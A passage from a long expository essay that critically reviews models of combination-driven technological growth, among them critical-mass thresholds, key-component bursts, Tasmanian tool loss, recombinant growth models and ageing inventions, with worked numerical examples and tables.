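But their approximation makes the system look more fragile than it is. It treats a good with r pairs as lost once its ingredients have suffered r losses, even if two of those losses hit the same pair. If a fifth of all goods disappear, any given pair breaks with probability 0.36, so a good with five pairs loses all of them with probability 0.36⁵, or 0.6%. The published formula gives about 5%. If every good has five pairs, both the formula and a direct calculation give an abrupt collapse, but the formula puts the tipping point at a loss of about 15% of all goods, while the direct calculation puts it at about a third.

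The same rules can therefore support either a poor economy or a rich one, depending on its history. *Towards a physics of evolution* describes a simulation with random inventions and losses. With r = 5 and a starting stock of 5.6% of possible goods, diversity switched abruptly back and forth between a low level and a high one.

This has a serious weakness as a model of technology, because it uses the same rules for inventing a good and for keeping it in production. The airplane came from the glider and the engine, but people would go on building airplanes if every glider vanished. A factory does need a steady supply of parts and materials, so a cascade of this kind could disrupt production. But people would still know how the products work, and they could restart production much faster than they invented the products.

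### Comparing the model with economic data

In *Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution*, Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2009) turned these ideas into a model of an economy in which new goods also drive out old ones. A good exists if more pairs of existing goods produce it than displace it. With a small probability p, a good appears or disappears regardless of this rule. In a simulation with 100 possible goods, a p of 0.01 kept the economy in constant upheaval. At 0.0001, long stable periods alternated with bursts of restructuring, and at 0.000001 the economy stopped changing.

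Thurner and colleagues compared the model with British GDP since 1950, American business failures since 1870 and American patents since 1790. All three, like the model, have quiet periods, bursts of activity and more extreme changes than a normal distribution would produce. They fitted power laws to the percentage changes over a year or less. The exponent measures how quickly large changes become rare. For GDP it was −2.8, close to the −2.6 for production in the model. For business failures it was −1.8, compared with −2.8 in the model, so large swings in failures are much more common in reality than in the model.

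This comparison provides little evidence about whether takeoff needs a critical stock of tools. Many kinds of model produce bursts and extreme changes, and in this model the economy fluctuates within a fixed list of possible goods. We would expect the same patterns in the data whether Britain and America had passed a threshold long ago or there had never been one.

Countries at different stages of development offer a better test. Klimek, Hausmann and Thurner (2011), in *Empirical confirmation of creative destruction from world trade data*, counted how many of about 800 product categories each country exported between 1984 and 2000. Countries that started with a middling number added the most, some of them explosively. Those that exported in few categories mostly stayed that way, and those that already exported in nearly all of them had little left to add. Klimek and colleagues regard this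 as the onset of the transition the model predicts.

The pattern fits a threshold, but it also fits an ordinary S-curve, which is steepest in the middle and has no threshold. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the countries at the bottom were stuck or just growing slowly, and 16 years is a short time to find out. War or bad government could also have held them back. Besides, these countries were mostly starting to export things that others already made, so the data reflect the spread of technology more than its invention.

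### Has anyone measured the parameters?

To tell whether a real society is above its critical size, we would need to know its success rate for combinations and its rate of loss. Nobody seems to have measured either for technology as a whole. Thurner and colleagues think one could map a real network of production rules in principle, but that the effort would be unrealistically large. They use random rules instead, while admitting that real ones have structure.

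Part of the difficulty is that a map of today's production would contain only the rules people have discovered, while the threshold also depends on the undiscovered ones. One could perhaps estimate the success rate from a field where researchers test combinations systematically and record their failures, as some chemists do. But researchers choose what to test, so their success rate would be higher than that of a random pair, and we could infer little from it about other fields.

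Losses seem easier to count, but it matters what counts as a loss. Steel and colleagues' example is the car, which put carriage makers and harness shops out of business. In Klimek and colleagues' trade data, products tended to disappear in the few years after others had appeared, but new products did not tend to follow disappearances. Both cases look like replacement. A country that stops exporting a product because it has found a better one has not become less able to invent, so including its discarded products in m would make the critical size look too large. Losses could hold a society below a threshold only when people forget how to do something and have nothing to put in its place.

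### Tools that small populations lost

The best-known case of such forgetting is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools at older Tasmanian sites but not at sites from the last few thousand years, and at some point the islanders also stopped catching fish. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians numbered perhaps 4,000 and had about two dozen kinds of tools, far fewer than the people on the mainland.

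The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, blames the small size of the population. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and occasionally a learner does better than the teacher, which happens more often when there are more learners. Average skill changes in each generation by −α + β × (0.577 + ln N), where N is the number of people who learn from one another. It rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The critical population is about 620 people if α is seven times β and about 1,700 if α is eight times β, so a slightly harder skill can need a much larger group.

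This is a threshold in the number of people, but a small population would raise the loss rate m and with it the critical number of tools, m/b. In the simple equation, a toolbase below the threshold dwindles to nothing, though no known society has lost all its tools. In Henrich's model, a group below the threshold loses its hardest skills but keeps those that are easy to copy, which is closer to what the Tasmanian record seems to show.

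In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies at the time of early European contact. The islands suit this test because their people fished in broadly similar seas. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But Hawaii's population was 250 times as large as Malekula's, and it had only about five and a half times as many kinds of tools. The societies in between don't fall into one group that had stalled and another that had taken off. The data therefore support an effect of population much more strongly than they support a threshold.

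Critics doubt even the first idea. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the way they lived, so losing other tools need not have been a failure of learning. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people often learn from their parents or from the majority, while Henrich's result depends on people copying the most skilled. They also note that studies of hunter-gatherers have generally found no link between population and the number of tools, while the risk of going hungry does predict the number of tools. Defenders of the theory reply that the size of an ethnic group is a poor measure of how many people share their knowledge. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody knows that number for most past societies. Better fishing tools can also feed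 more people, so some of the correlation in Oceania may exist because better tools increased the population.

Tasmania is probably the strongest evidence that isolation can make a society lose some of its technology. But it is a single case, and the islanders had no writing and no neighbours to relearn from. An engineer today can look up how to build a steam engine, and if a technique is lost in one country, it likely survives in another. The rate of forgetting in a connected, literate world must therefore be very low, which makes the critical size m/b very low too. If there is still a threshold for modern technology, it more likely comes from running out of promising combinations to test.

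## The view that jumps come from single key components

A society's tools may suddenly multiply because it has found one especially useful tool, not because it has passed a critical number of them. The steam engine, the transistor and the laser each soon made many other inventions possible, and some researchers think that bursts of invention generally start with one such enabling component. In the purest form of this view, the number of tools a society already has doesn't matter. Quiet periods last until someone happens to find an enabling component, so a small stock of tools can start growing quickly while a large one does not.

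### Circuits built from one gate

The best-known demonstration is the experiment that produced the eight-bit adder. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) started their program with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is false only when both of its inputs are true. Enough of these gates can form any other logic circuit. The program also had a list of 87 needs, which included negation, AND, OR and exclusive OR with up to 15 inputs, and circuits that add or compare two numbers of up to eight bits.

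At each step, the program picks up to 12 components, wires them together at random and checks the outputs for every possible input. It keeps the new circuit if that circuit comes closer to meeting some need than any existing one, or does the same job at a lower cost, which depends on the number of parts. Because the program keeps partly correct circuits, it can build a difficult circuit in stages. For example, it kept a circuit that got the two higher digits of a two-bit sum right but the lowest digit wrong, and a later combination corrected the error.

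With the full list of needs, the most complex circuits after 250,000 steps included a four-bit adder and eight-input versions of AND, OR and exclusive OR, though no single run found everything. The eight-bit adder appeared in fewer than 64,000 steps with a shorter list that contained only needs that help with addition. With a broader list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to find even a four-bit adder.

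Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution*, another excerpt from his book, describes long gaps in which little happened, followed by miniature "Cambrian explosions". A full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit, might appear after 32,000 steps, and adders for two-, three- and four-bit numbers would follow fairly quickly. Once the program had found OR, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs.

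Arthur and Polak also removed the full adder from the shorter list of needs. The program then failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. This is strong evidence that some needs act as stepping stones, but weaker evidence that a single component does, because removing the need for a full adder also removed the program's basis for keeping the near misses that lead to one. In some runs that included this need, the program found the two-bit adder before the full adder, because the same near misses were useful for both. It could therefore build a two-bit adder without a finished full adder, as long as it kept the partial solutions.

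The bursts also depend partly on the list of needs. It includes OR with every number of inputs from 2 to 15, so after the program finds its first OR circuit, there are 13 similar ones left to find. When Arthur and Polak used random functions as the intermediate needs, the program did worse, and it often failed to meet complicated needs that had no repeating pattern. Human needs don't come in such neat families, so we expect real bursts to be less regular.

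The order of discovery can affect which component looks like the key one. In some runs, the program found implication (if A, then B) before negation, although negation is simpler. It then used implication in many later circuits, until negation and other simpler parts replaced it.

When the program found a better circuit for some function, it replaced the old one everywhere at once. Sometimes the old circuit's parts had no other use, so they dropped out too, along with their own parts. Most of these waves of replacement were small and a few were large, with sizes roughly following a power law. Arthur and Polak think the network may be in self-organised criticality, like a sandpile on which one more grain can start a slide of any size. They admit that the evidence is only suggestive, because the network never contained many circuits and the range of sizes is therefore short.

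In *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, Suyama and Sato (2020) ran a modified version with 16 needs and up to eight agents, who worked separately but shared their circuits after each trial. In all 20 runs with one agent, the number of inventions repeatedly rose fast and then levelled off. Suyama and Sato think it levelled off whenever the agent had exhausted what a key circuit made possible, but they noticed the pattern only after the fact and call it open to debate. No single-agent run met all 16 needs within 100,000 trials, while every run with eight agents did so in 37,000 to 77,000. However, eight agents invented less than eight times as fast as one.

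*An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, asks what predictive power his theory provides. The circuits suggest that invention will come in bursts and that a few components will be used far more than the rest, but they can't be used to predict which component will start the next burst, or when.

### Rare leaps that open whole toolkits

Archaeologists often find long periods with little change in tools, followed by short periods in which several new kinds appear. To explain this pattern, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, simulated a population in which each person has a small chance of making a "lucky leap", a groundbreaking invention that does not depend on existing tools. Each leap makes between 1 and 20 related tools possible, and people find these much more easily than they make leaps. A fishing net, for example,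 creates a use for weights to sink it and may suggest similar nets for catching animals on land.

In one simulation, each of 100 people has a 0.2% chance of making a leap per time step, so the population makes one every five steps on average. Each leap and its follow-up tools form a burst that adds 11.5 tools on average. If no tools are lost, the stock grows in jumps, but its long-run growth is linear, at about 2.3 tools per step. Bursts are no more likely or larger in a population with 2,000 tools than in one with 20.

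This changes when new leaps can combine with older tools. Suppose a fifth of possible combinations are useful. If leaps combine only with one another, the 11th leap adds two useful combinations on average and the 101st adds 20, so the number of combinations grows roughly with the square of time. If a new leap can also combine with earlier combinations, each leap increases the total number of leaps and useful combinations by about a fifth, and growth is exponential. The total stays finite at every date in both cases, because leaps arrive at the same average rate however large the total is.

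In an extension of the model, a combination can also be a leap. Leaps then become more frequent as the stock grows, and for some parameter values growth is faster than exponential. The steps may also merge into a smooth curve. This extension closely resembles the TAP equation, so it matters whether leaps are independent of existing tools. A Stone Age snare may have been, but the first transistor required purified germanium and extensive knowledge of physics.

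The model also allows sudden losses. If people forget how to make nets, they lose the sinkers too, and they recover them only after another rare leap. If they forget only the sinkers, they soon reinvent them, because they still have nets that need sinking. Archaeological evidence that whole groups of related tools disappeared together would support the model. However, a change in climate can also make many tools useless at once, and Kolodny and colleagues simulate that too.

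They also consider a rival explanation for the bursts, in which a stock of tools might stay at the level where losses balance inventions until a change in population, climate or human intelligence moves that level. A follow-up, *Game-Changing Innovations*, concludes that leaps may explain the small, frequent bursts but are less likely to fully explain the great upheavals. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations and suggests that more contact between them could also cause large bursts. Each population may then acquire tools that the others already had, which would look like a burst of invention at any one site.

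### How useful a component is depends on the others

Suppose a cook knows five recipes: meringue (eggs and sugar), pancakes (flour, eggs and milk), custard (eggs, milk and sugar), shortbread (flour, butter and sugar) and cake (flour, butter, sugar and eggs). With flour, butter, milk and sugar in the kitchen, the cook can make only shortbread. Adding eggs makes the other four possible at once. Adding eggs to a kitchen that contained only sugar would make one recipe possible, and adding them to an empty kitchen would make none possible.

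Eggs therefore look like the key component. But if the cook already had eggs and everything else except sugar, the only possible recipe would be pancakes, and adding sugar would complete the other four. Whichever of the two arrives last gets the credit. (Ingredients do differ in importance, though, since butter can never complete more than two of these recipes.)

Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, define a component's usefulness as the number of products it makes possible, given the other components at hand. They measured how usefulness changes as components accumulate, using three data sets:

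| Products | Components | Changes in the ranking by usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 79,258 English words | 26 letters | few |
| 56,498 recipes | 381 ingredients | some |
| 1,158 software products | 993 development tools | many |

The ranking of components by how many products they make possible can change as more components become available, because some components tend to appear in complicated products. A component in a product with c components is useful there only if the other c − 1 are available. If the number of available components triples, the chance of having all the others rises by a factor of about 3^(c−1), which is 3 for a recipe with two ingredients and 2,187 for one with eight. In a kitchen with 127 ingredients, cocoa makes 89 recipes possible and cayenne 43. With all 381 ingredients, cayenne makes 7,950 possible and cocoa 4,801, because the average cayenne recipe has 10.6 ingredients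 and the average cocoa recipe has 7.2.

Fink and colleagues argue that one can forecast such crossovers. From the recipes possible in the small kitchen, they predict 3,569 cayenne recipes and 1,485 cocoa recipes in the large one. They describe the errors as 9% and 13% on a logarithmic scale, but the true numbers are 2.2 and 3.2 times the predicted ones. The prediction that cayenne would overtake cocoa also depends on a single recipe with eight ingredients, which contributes 2,187 of the 3,569. Without it, the forecast for cayenne would be 1,382, below the one for cocoa.

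These results suggest that the number of available components matters. Tripling the number of ingredients raised the number of possible recipes from 597 to 56,498, and no ingredient made many recipes possible when few others were available. But they also support a weaker form of the single-component view, that some components make far more products possible than others once the components they combine with exist. Such a component may look useless when it first appears, and the burst of new products may come much later. The data cover only products that people had already made, so they don't show how long people would take to think of a product once it was possible.

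### An urn that fills up as people explore

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) presents a simple model of how one new thing leads to another. The model is an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for something a person might encounter, such as a song or an invention. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes familiar things more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls in new colours, which represent the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.

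Let D be the number of different colours drawn after t draws. Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so there are about νD undrawn colours in the urn. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is that number divided by the total number of balls:

dD/dt ≈ νD / [(ν + 1)D + ρt]

If ν is smaller than ρ, D eventually becomes small compared with t, and the right-hand side is close to (ν/ρ) × D/t, so D grows as t^(ν/ρ). With ν = 5 and ρ = 8, the exponent is 0.625, so ten times as many draws produce only about 4.2 times as many novelties. Growth is sublinear because familiar things accumulate faster than novelties, which become an ever smaller share of draws even though each one makes others possible. If ν equals ρ, D grows as t/log t, and if ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to t.

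Triggering still makes a big difference. In Hoppe's older urn model, novelties don't lead to other novelties, and *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) points out that their number then grows only logarithmically. Each tenfold increase in draws adds the same number of novelties.

Tria and colleagues compared the model with words in books, music listening, Wikipedia edits and tags on web bookmarks. Growth was sublinear in all four, with exponents from 0.45 for words to 0.78 for tags. Songs by the same writer, and Wikipedia pages that grew out of the same parent page, also clustered in time more than in randomly reshuffled copies of the data. The model reproduced these clusters only after Tria and colleagues added a rule that makes each draw more likely to be related to the last one. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) reports that the long-run exponents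 alone do not determine how novelties group into avalanches in the urn model.

The clusters are weaker evidence of triggering than they seem. Playing a new album from start to finish produces a cluster of novelties, but hearing the first song hardly makes it possible to hear the second. Most of these novelties are also new only to the person who encounters them.

Sublinear growth in the urn doesn't rule out a technological takeoff either. Time in the model is measured in draws, so if the total number of draws grows by 4% a year, an exponent of 0.625 makes novelties grow exponentially, at 2.5% a year. Each draw yields at most one novelty, so D can never exceed t, and a model built this way can't produce an explosion in its own units of time, whatever happens in the world.

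### Telling a key component from a critical stock

The society in the earlier example has a critical size of 200 tools and starts with 220. A second hypothetical society also starts with 220 tools but has no critical size. It gains 0.8 tools a year until year 50, when someone invents a component that quickly leads to a family of 11 tools. The family then grows by 6.9% a year, while the rest of the stock still gains 0.8 tools a year.

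| Year | Tools with a critical size | Tools with a key component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 220 |
| 25 | 235 | 240 |
| 50 | 266 | 271 |
| 75 | 338 | 338 |
| 100 | 609 | 609 |

A historian with only a rough count of tools every 25 years could not tell the two societies apart. By year 115, the first would have about 2,140 tools and the second only about 1,150, but by then a change in either society's circumstances could easily have altered its path. The numbers for the second society were chosen to match the first, and with this much freedom one could match many other curves.

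Knowing which component arrived just before the takeoff doesn't show whether that component was special or only happened to come last. Some tool always takes a society past the critical size, just as eggs or sugar can complete the cook's four recipes. This applies to both the steam engine and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

A better test is to compare several societies or fields. If a key component is responsible, bursts should follow its arrival whether the existing stock of tools is small or large, and similar societies without it should have no burst. If there is a critical size, bursts should begin at about the same stock size, whichever tool comes last. Trade and conquest sometimes provide evidence, when outsiders bring a component to a society with few tools. A burst would then favour the key-component explanation, unless the outsiders also brought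 many other tools. The absence of a burst is harder to interpret, because the society may lack the tools that the component must be combined with.

After a key component arrives, most of the additional tools should contain it or descend from it, while growth past a critical size should draw on many unrelated parts of the stock. But very old components are part of almost everything. Every circuit in Arthur and Polak's experiment descends from the NAND gate, including those found in the quiet periods. A test should therefore compare tools invented before the burst with those invented during it, and the suspected component with others of similar age.

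A critical-mass transition and a lucky leap may also look different before the takeoff. In random catalytic sets, takeoff begins when each new good leads directly to more than one further good on average. When it leads to only 0.5, the chain it starts averages two goods, counting itself, and at 0.9 the chain averages ten. Chains that start from unrelated inventions should therefore become longer if a stock is slowly approaching its critical size, whereas a lucky leap requires no such build-up. To see the difference, researchers would need good records of the period before takeoff, when there were few inventions.

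The period after a jump may be easier to observe. A key component's family eventually runs out of new members, and growth should then slow until the next key component arrives. If leaps don't depend on how many tools people already have, the average wait should stay about the same as tools accumulate. A single burst followed by a plateau is weak evidence for this view, since a society that passes a critical size also slows down once it has made most of what is possible. Several bursts separated by long waits would be much harder to explain with a single critical size.

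## The view that limits on search and reuse prevent an explosion

For about a century, GDP per head has grown at a steady rate, although the number of possible combinations must have grown enormously. An equation that goes to infinity doesn't explain this steady growth. Some economists and physicists accept that new technologies come from combining old ones, but argue that something limits the process. People may be able to try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, or old technologies may stop being useful as ingredients.

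### Resources take over from ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. He also cites Edison, who tried thousands of materials before finding a light bulb filament that worked. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited much more by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by our ability to come up with them.

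Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, sets out the steps of the model. A society has A ideas and combines them m at a time. In each period it considers only the combinations that it could not have made before. If ideas combine in pairs, for example, going from 100 ideas to 110 makes 1,045 new pairs possible. Call the number of new combinations H, and suppose the society spends J on testing them, or J/H on each. The chance that a combination succeeds, π, rises with this spending but with diminishing returns. The number of new ideas is then:

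ΔA = H × π(J/H)

If π were constant, the growth rate of A would keep rising. But when H grows faster than J, the society has less to spend on each combination, and π falls. Suppose that spending x million dollars on a combination gives it a chance of success of 1% × x/(x + 1). (This formula is only an illustration.) With a budget of a billion dollars, the society gets:

| New combinations | Spending on each | Chance of success | New ideas |
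|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | 0.91% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 0.091% | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | 0.0099% | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

In the first row, doubling the budget would produce only about 5% more new ideas, because the society is short of combinations. In the last row, doubling the budget would double the number of new ideas, and a further tenfold increase in combinations would add almost none.

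When spending per combination is small, π(J/H) is close to π′(0) × J/H, where π′(0) is the chance of success from the first dollar spent on a combination. Multiplying by the H combinations gives π′(0) × J new ideas. A new idea therefore costs 1/π′(0), or $100 million in the example, however many combinations are available. If the society spends a fixed share of its output on research, and output grows in proportion to ideas, then the number of new ideas is proportional to the existing stock, and growth is exponential.

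This result holds only if π′(0) is finite. If the chance of success rose with the square root of spending, for example, the first dollar would be infinitely productive. A society could keep lowering the cost of each new idea by spreading its budget over more candidates. If ideas were combined in pairs, the number of new ideas would grow as A², and the stock of ideas would become infinite in finite time.

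Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's formula for the long-run growth rate. If capital earns a third of income, as in the GDP model of Koppl and colleagues, the formula becomes:

g = θ × (share of output invested in capital)^(1/3) × (share spent on research × L × π′(0))^(2/3)

Here θ is a constant and L is the labour force. Doubling the research share raises growth by about 59%. The number of ideas in each combination, m, doesn't appear in the formula, so long-run growth is the same whether people combine two ideas at a time or ten.

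*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* shows when resources would start to limit growth in the earlier example of 100 ideas. If each test costs a million dollars, the entire US GDP of 2020 would pay for 21 million tests a year. The sixth round produces about 1.6 million new pairs, and testing them would take less than a tenth of GDP. The seventh produces about 153 million, more than the country could test even if it did nothing else. Growth would accelerate until then and settle to a constant rate, since each new technology adds income that pays for further research.

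### A narrow path between stagnation and explosion

In Weitzman's model, steady growth depends on the cost of a new idea staying the same as ideas accumulate. Growth can halt if combining ideas gets harder and ideas matter enough for output, and the model can produce a singularity if combining them gets easier.

A small change in how the cost of new ideas responds to the existing stock can determine whether growth explodes or fades. Suppose that the stock of ideas is growing at 2% a year, and that the cost of a new idea falls by 10% each time the stock doubles. The growth rate then rises slowly, and the stock becomes infinite after about 330 years. If the cost instead rises by 10% with each doubling, the growth rate falls by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in ideas and tends towards zero. Growth stays exponential at a constant rate only if the cost doesn't change as the stock grows,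 and nothing in the logic of combination explains why that should be so.

Population causes a second difficulty. In the formula for g, doubling L has the same effect as doubling the research share. World population roughly quadrupled during the twentieth century, which would have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5. Tsur and Zemel avoid this by holding the labour force constant. If population grew, growth in their version of the model would also keep accelerating, unless ideas became more expensive at just the right rate.

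Weitzman took the research share as given. Tsur and Zemel let the society choose it, and found that growth then needs two conditions. The long-run return on capital must exceed the rate at which people discount the future, and the society must start with enough capital. A society below this capital threshold gives up on research and stagnates. The threshold can arise because ideas are expensive when there are few of them. In the example with the 1% limit, a society with A ideas gets about A new pairs from each new idea, and an idea costs 100A/(A − 100) million dollars. This is about $111 million with 1,000 ideas and $200 million with 200. The cost becomes infinite at 100 ideas, because even unlimited spending would then produce only one success for each new idea. A backlog of untested pairs can let a smaller stock of ideas grow past this point. Privileggi (2013), in *Takeoff vs. Stagnation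 in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, developed numerical methods to estimate the capital threshold.

A limit on resources therefore prevents explosive growth but does not necessarily remove the threshold for sustained growth. A poor society may stagnate while a richer one takes off and eventually grows at a constant rate.

### The best of a vast number of recipes

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) finds it disappointing that combination plays almost no part in Weitzman's growth rate. His own model also accounts for the quality of ideas. A light bulb, for example, is valuable mostly because it is better than a candle, and only slightly because it adds a second source of light.

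In the model, a society has N ingredients and every subset of them is a recipe, so there are 2^N recipes. Each recipe's productivity is drawn at random from the same distribution, and the society uses only the best recipe. Suppose that half of all recipes have a productivity above 1, a quarter above 2, an eighth above 3 and so on. Then about one recipe in 2^N has a productivity above N, so the best of 2^N recipes has a productivity of about N. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from 1,024 to over a million, but it raises the best productivity only from about 10 to about 20. If N grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by about 2% a year.

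The same reasoning works for other distributions. If the society has tested K recipes and the best has productivity Z, the chance that the next recipe beats it is about 1/K. One can therefore estimate Z by solving K × F̄(Z) = 1, where F̄(Z) is the share of all possible recipes with productivity above Z. Jones proves that, for any continuous distribution, K × F̄(Z) varies randomly around an average of 1 when K is large.

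What matters most is the tail of the distribution, which determines how rare very good recipes are:

| Distribution of productivity | How the best recipe grows with N | Increase when N goes from 100 to 200 | Growth over time if N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | log N | 1.16-fold | linear |
| Normal | √N | 1.43-fold | exponential, at half the rate of N |
| Exponential | N | 2-fold | exponential, at the same rate as N |
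| Lognormal | e^(1.18√N) | about 140-fold | growth rate keeps rising |
| Pareto (one recipe in x² is better than x) | 2^(N/2) | about 10^15-fold | growth rate rises faster still |

Growth is exponential only if the productivity of recipes follows a normal, exponential or similar distribution, which balances the growing number of recipes. If the distribution is instead lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed, and the number of ingredients, N, grows at 2% a year, productivity would grow at about 12% a year when N is 100 and 24% when N is 400. Jones describes this as explosive, but productivity doesn't become infinite at any date, because N and the number of recipes stay finite.

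Innovation researchers have little basis for choosing one tail shape over another. A normal distribution is a natural guess if a recipe's productivity is the sum of many small independent effects, and a lognormal is if the effects multiply. In the lognormal case, growth should accelerate. Jones accepts that the real distribution may be Pareto, but he thinks a model should not have to assume this to produce growth.

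Nor does N grow by itself. Jones assumes that researchers add ingredients at this rate:

dN/dt = αR^λ N^φ

R is the number of researchers. λ is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, and φ is positive if past discoveries make the next ones easier. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then N grows at λn/(1 − φ) in the long run. With λ = 1, φ = 0, a normal distribution and the number of researchers growing by 2% a year, productivity grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, N increases by the same number of ingredients each year, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. In this model, combination can sustain exponential growth only if the number of researchers also grows exponentially.

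Jones tested his model against an earlier one by Samuel Kortum, in which an exponentially growing number of recipes is drawn from a Pareto distribution. In Kortum's model, each improvement is large, so a constant number each year sustains steady growth. In Jones's model, improvements become small relative to what already exists, so their number must grow. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fit Kortum's model. By 2019, however, the patent office was granting 390,000 a year, about half of them to foreigners. Changes in patent law may explain some of the increase, but a count of breakthrough patents, identified from their text, also rose more than twentyfold over a century.

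This evidence favours many small improvements over a constant number of large ones, but it is a weak test of combination, because any model with small improvements and a growing number of researchers would predict more patents. The number of breakthrough patents also stayed fairly level from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, while GDP per head grew more steadily. Jones suggests that long delays and measurement problems partly explain this mismatch.

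### Sorting through the recipes

With 50 ingredients there are about 10^15 recipes, and each new ingredient doubles that number. Jones assumes that researchers evaluate all of them. He defends this by pointing out that people can dismiss bad recipes quickly, just as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. He also calculates that the number of recipes that beat the previous best is manageable. Each new ingredient yields on average about 0.69 new records for a given product, however many recipes there already are.

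But researchers can limit their work to the record-breakers only if they know which recipes those are. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a two-stage process in which researchers sort through the possibilities without using any resources, then spend resources only on the promising ones. If sorting also takes resources, growth slows sharply. Suppose researchers have tested all the recipes from 50 ingredients and can test 2% more recipes each year. With an exponential tail, productivity then grows by only about 0.06% a year, and the rate keeps falling.

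Weitzman's model includes the cost of tests but assumes that success doesn't become rarer, whereas Jones's model lets success become rarer but treats sorting as free. If tests are costly and success also becomes rarer, growth fades away. This makes the steady growth of the past century harder to explain, unless researchers are very good at recognising promising combinations. Jones notes that research teams have grown and that patents combine more technologies than they used to, which may mean that evaluating recipes is getting harder.

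Economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl assume that researchers' ability to search weakens as the number of combinations grows. In their model, growth slows but doesn't stop.

Thin tails can also weaken firms' incentive to pay for research. With the exponential distribution in the example above, the best recipe beats the second best by about 1.4 points on average, however many ingredients there are. This lead is 2.9% when the best recipe scores 50, but only 1.4% when it scores 100. If a firm's profit margin depends on its percentage lead over the next best firm, the reward for innovation shrinks as recipes improve. Jones shows that growth could continue if society allocated resources in the best way, but says that a standard market of this kind would do much less research.

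### Technologies that age

Even if searching takes no effort, growth can slow because old technologies become less useful as ingredients. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, number inventions in order of appearance. When there are N inventions, the age of invention τ is N − τ, the number of inventions that have come after it.

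In the first version of their model, the chance that an invention serves as an ingredient falls as a power of its age, age^(−γ). Adding this up over all inventions gives the usable stock:

∫₀^N (N − τ)^(−γ) dτ = N^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.5, 10,000 inventions are worth about as much as 200 new ones (more exactly, 200 inventions of age 1), and 40,000 are worth about as much as 400. If an invention needs k ingredients, the rate of invention is proportional to the usable stock raised to the power k:

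dN/dt = μ × N^((1−γ)k)/(1 − γ)^k

As with any equation of this kind, the stock becomes infinite in a finite time if the exponent is above 1. So a singularity requires:

k > 1/(1 − γ)

This is a phase boundary. Without ageing (γ = 0), any k above 1 produces a singularity, so pairs are enough. At γ = 0.5, pairs produce exactly exponential growth and triples produce a singularity. At γ = 0.8, a singularity requires more than five ingredients per invention. The formula applies only when γ is below 1. When γ is above 1, if we count ages from 1 to avoid dividing by zero, the usable stock levels off and growth becomes linear for any k.

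Needing more ingredients makes an explosion more likely because, as in the TAP equation, there are so many large combinations. If those combinations are also much harder to make work, we can learn little about the real world from the boundary.

In the second version, the chance falls exponentially with age, as e^(−γ × age). The usable stock is then (1 − e^(−γN))/γ, which can never exceed 1/γ. With pairs:

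dN/dt = (μ/γ²) × (1 − e^(−γN))²

While N is much smaller than 1/γ, nearly all inventions are still usable, and growth is close to hyperbolic, with dN/dt = μN². Once N is much larger than 1/γ, N grows linearly at a rate of μ/γ². Solé and colleagues compare the obsolete inventions to a black hole that expands as fast as the total stock of inventions, so that the number of usable inventions stays the same.

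Take a society that starts with 100 inventions, with μ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.001. Without ageing, the stock would become infinite after 100 years. With it, the doubling times are:

| Stock | Years to double |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 57 |
| 200 to 400 | 33 |
| 400 to 800 | 21 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 17 |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 20 |
| 3,200 to 6,400 | 33 |
| 6,400 to 12,800 | 64 |

For nearly 130 years, this society's doubling times shorten as they would in a process heading for a singularity. A hyperbolic stretch in real data, such as the one Solé and colleagues fit to recent American patents, therefore doesn't mean that growth will keep accelerating.

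The eventual growth is linear only if μ stays constant. If the number of inventors, and with it μ, grows by 1% a year, the yearly number of inventions eventually grows by 1% a year too. Exponential ageing rules out a singularity here but still allows exponential growth.

### Age in inventions and age in years

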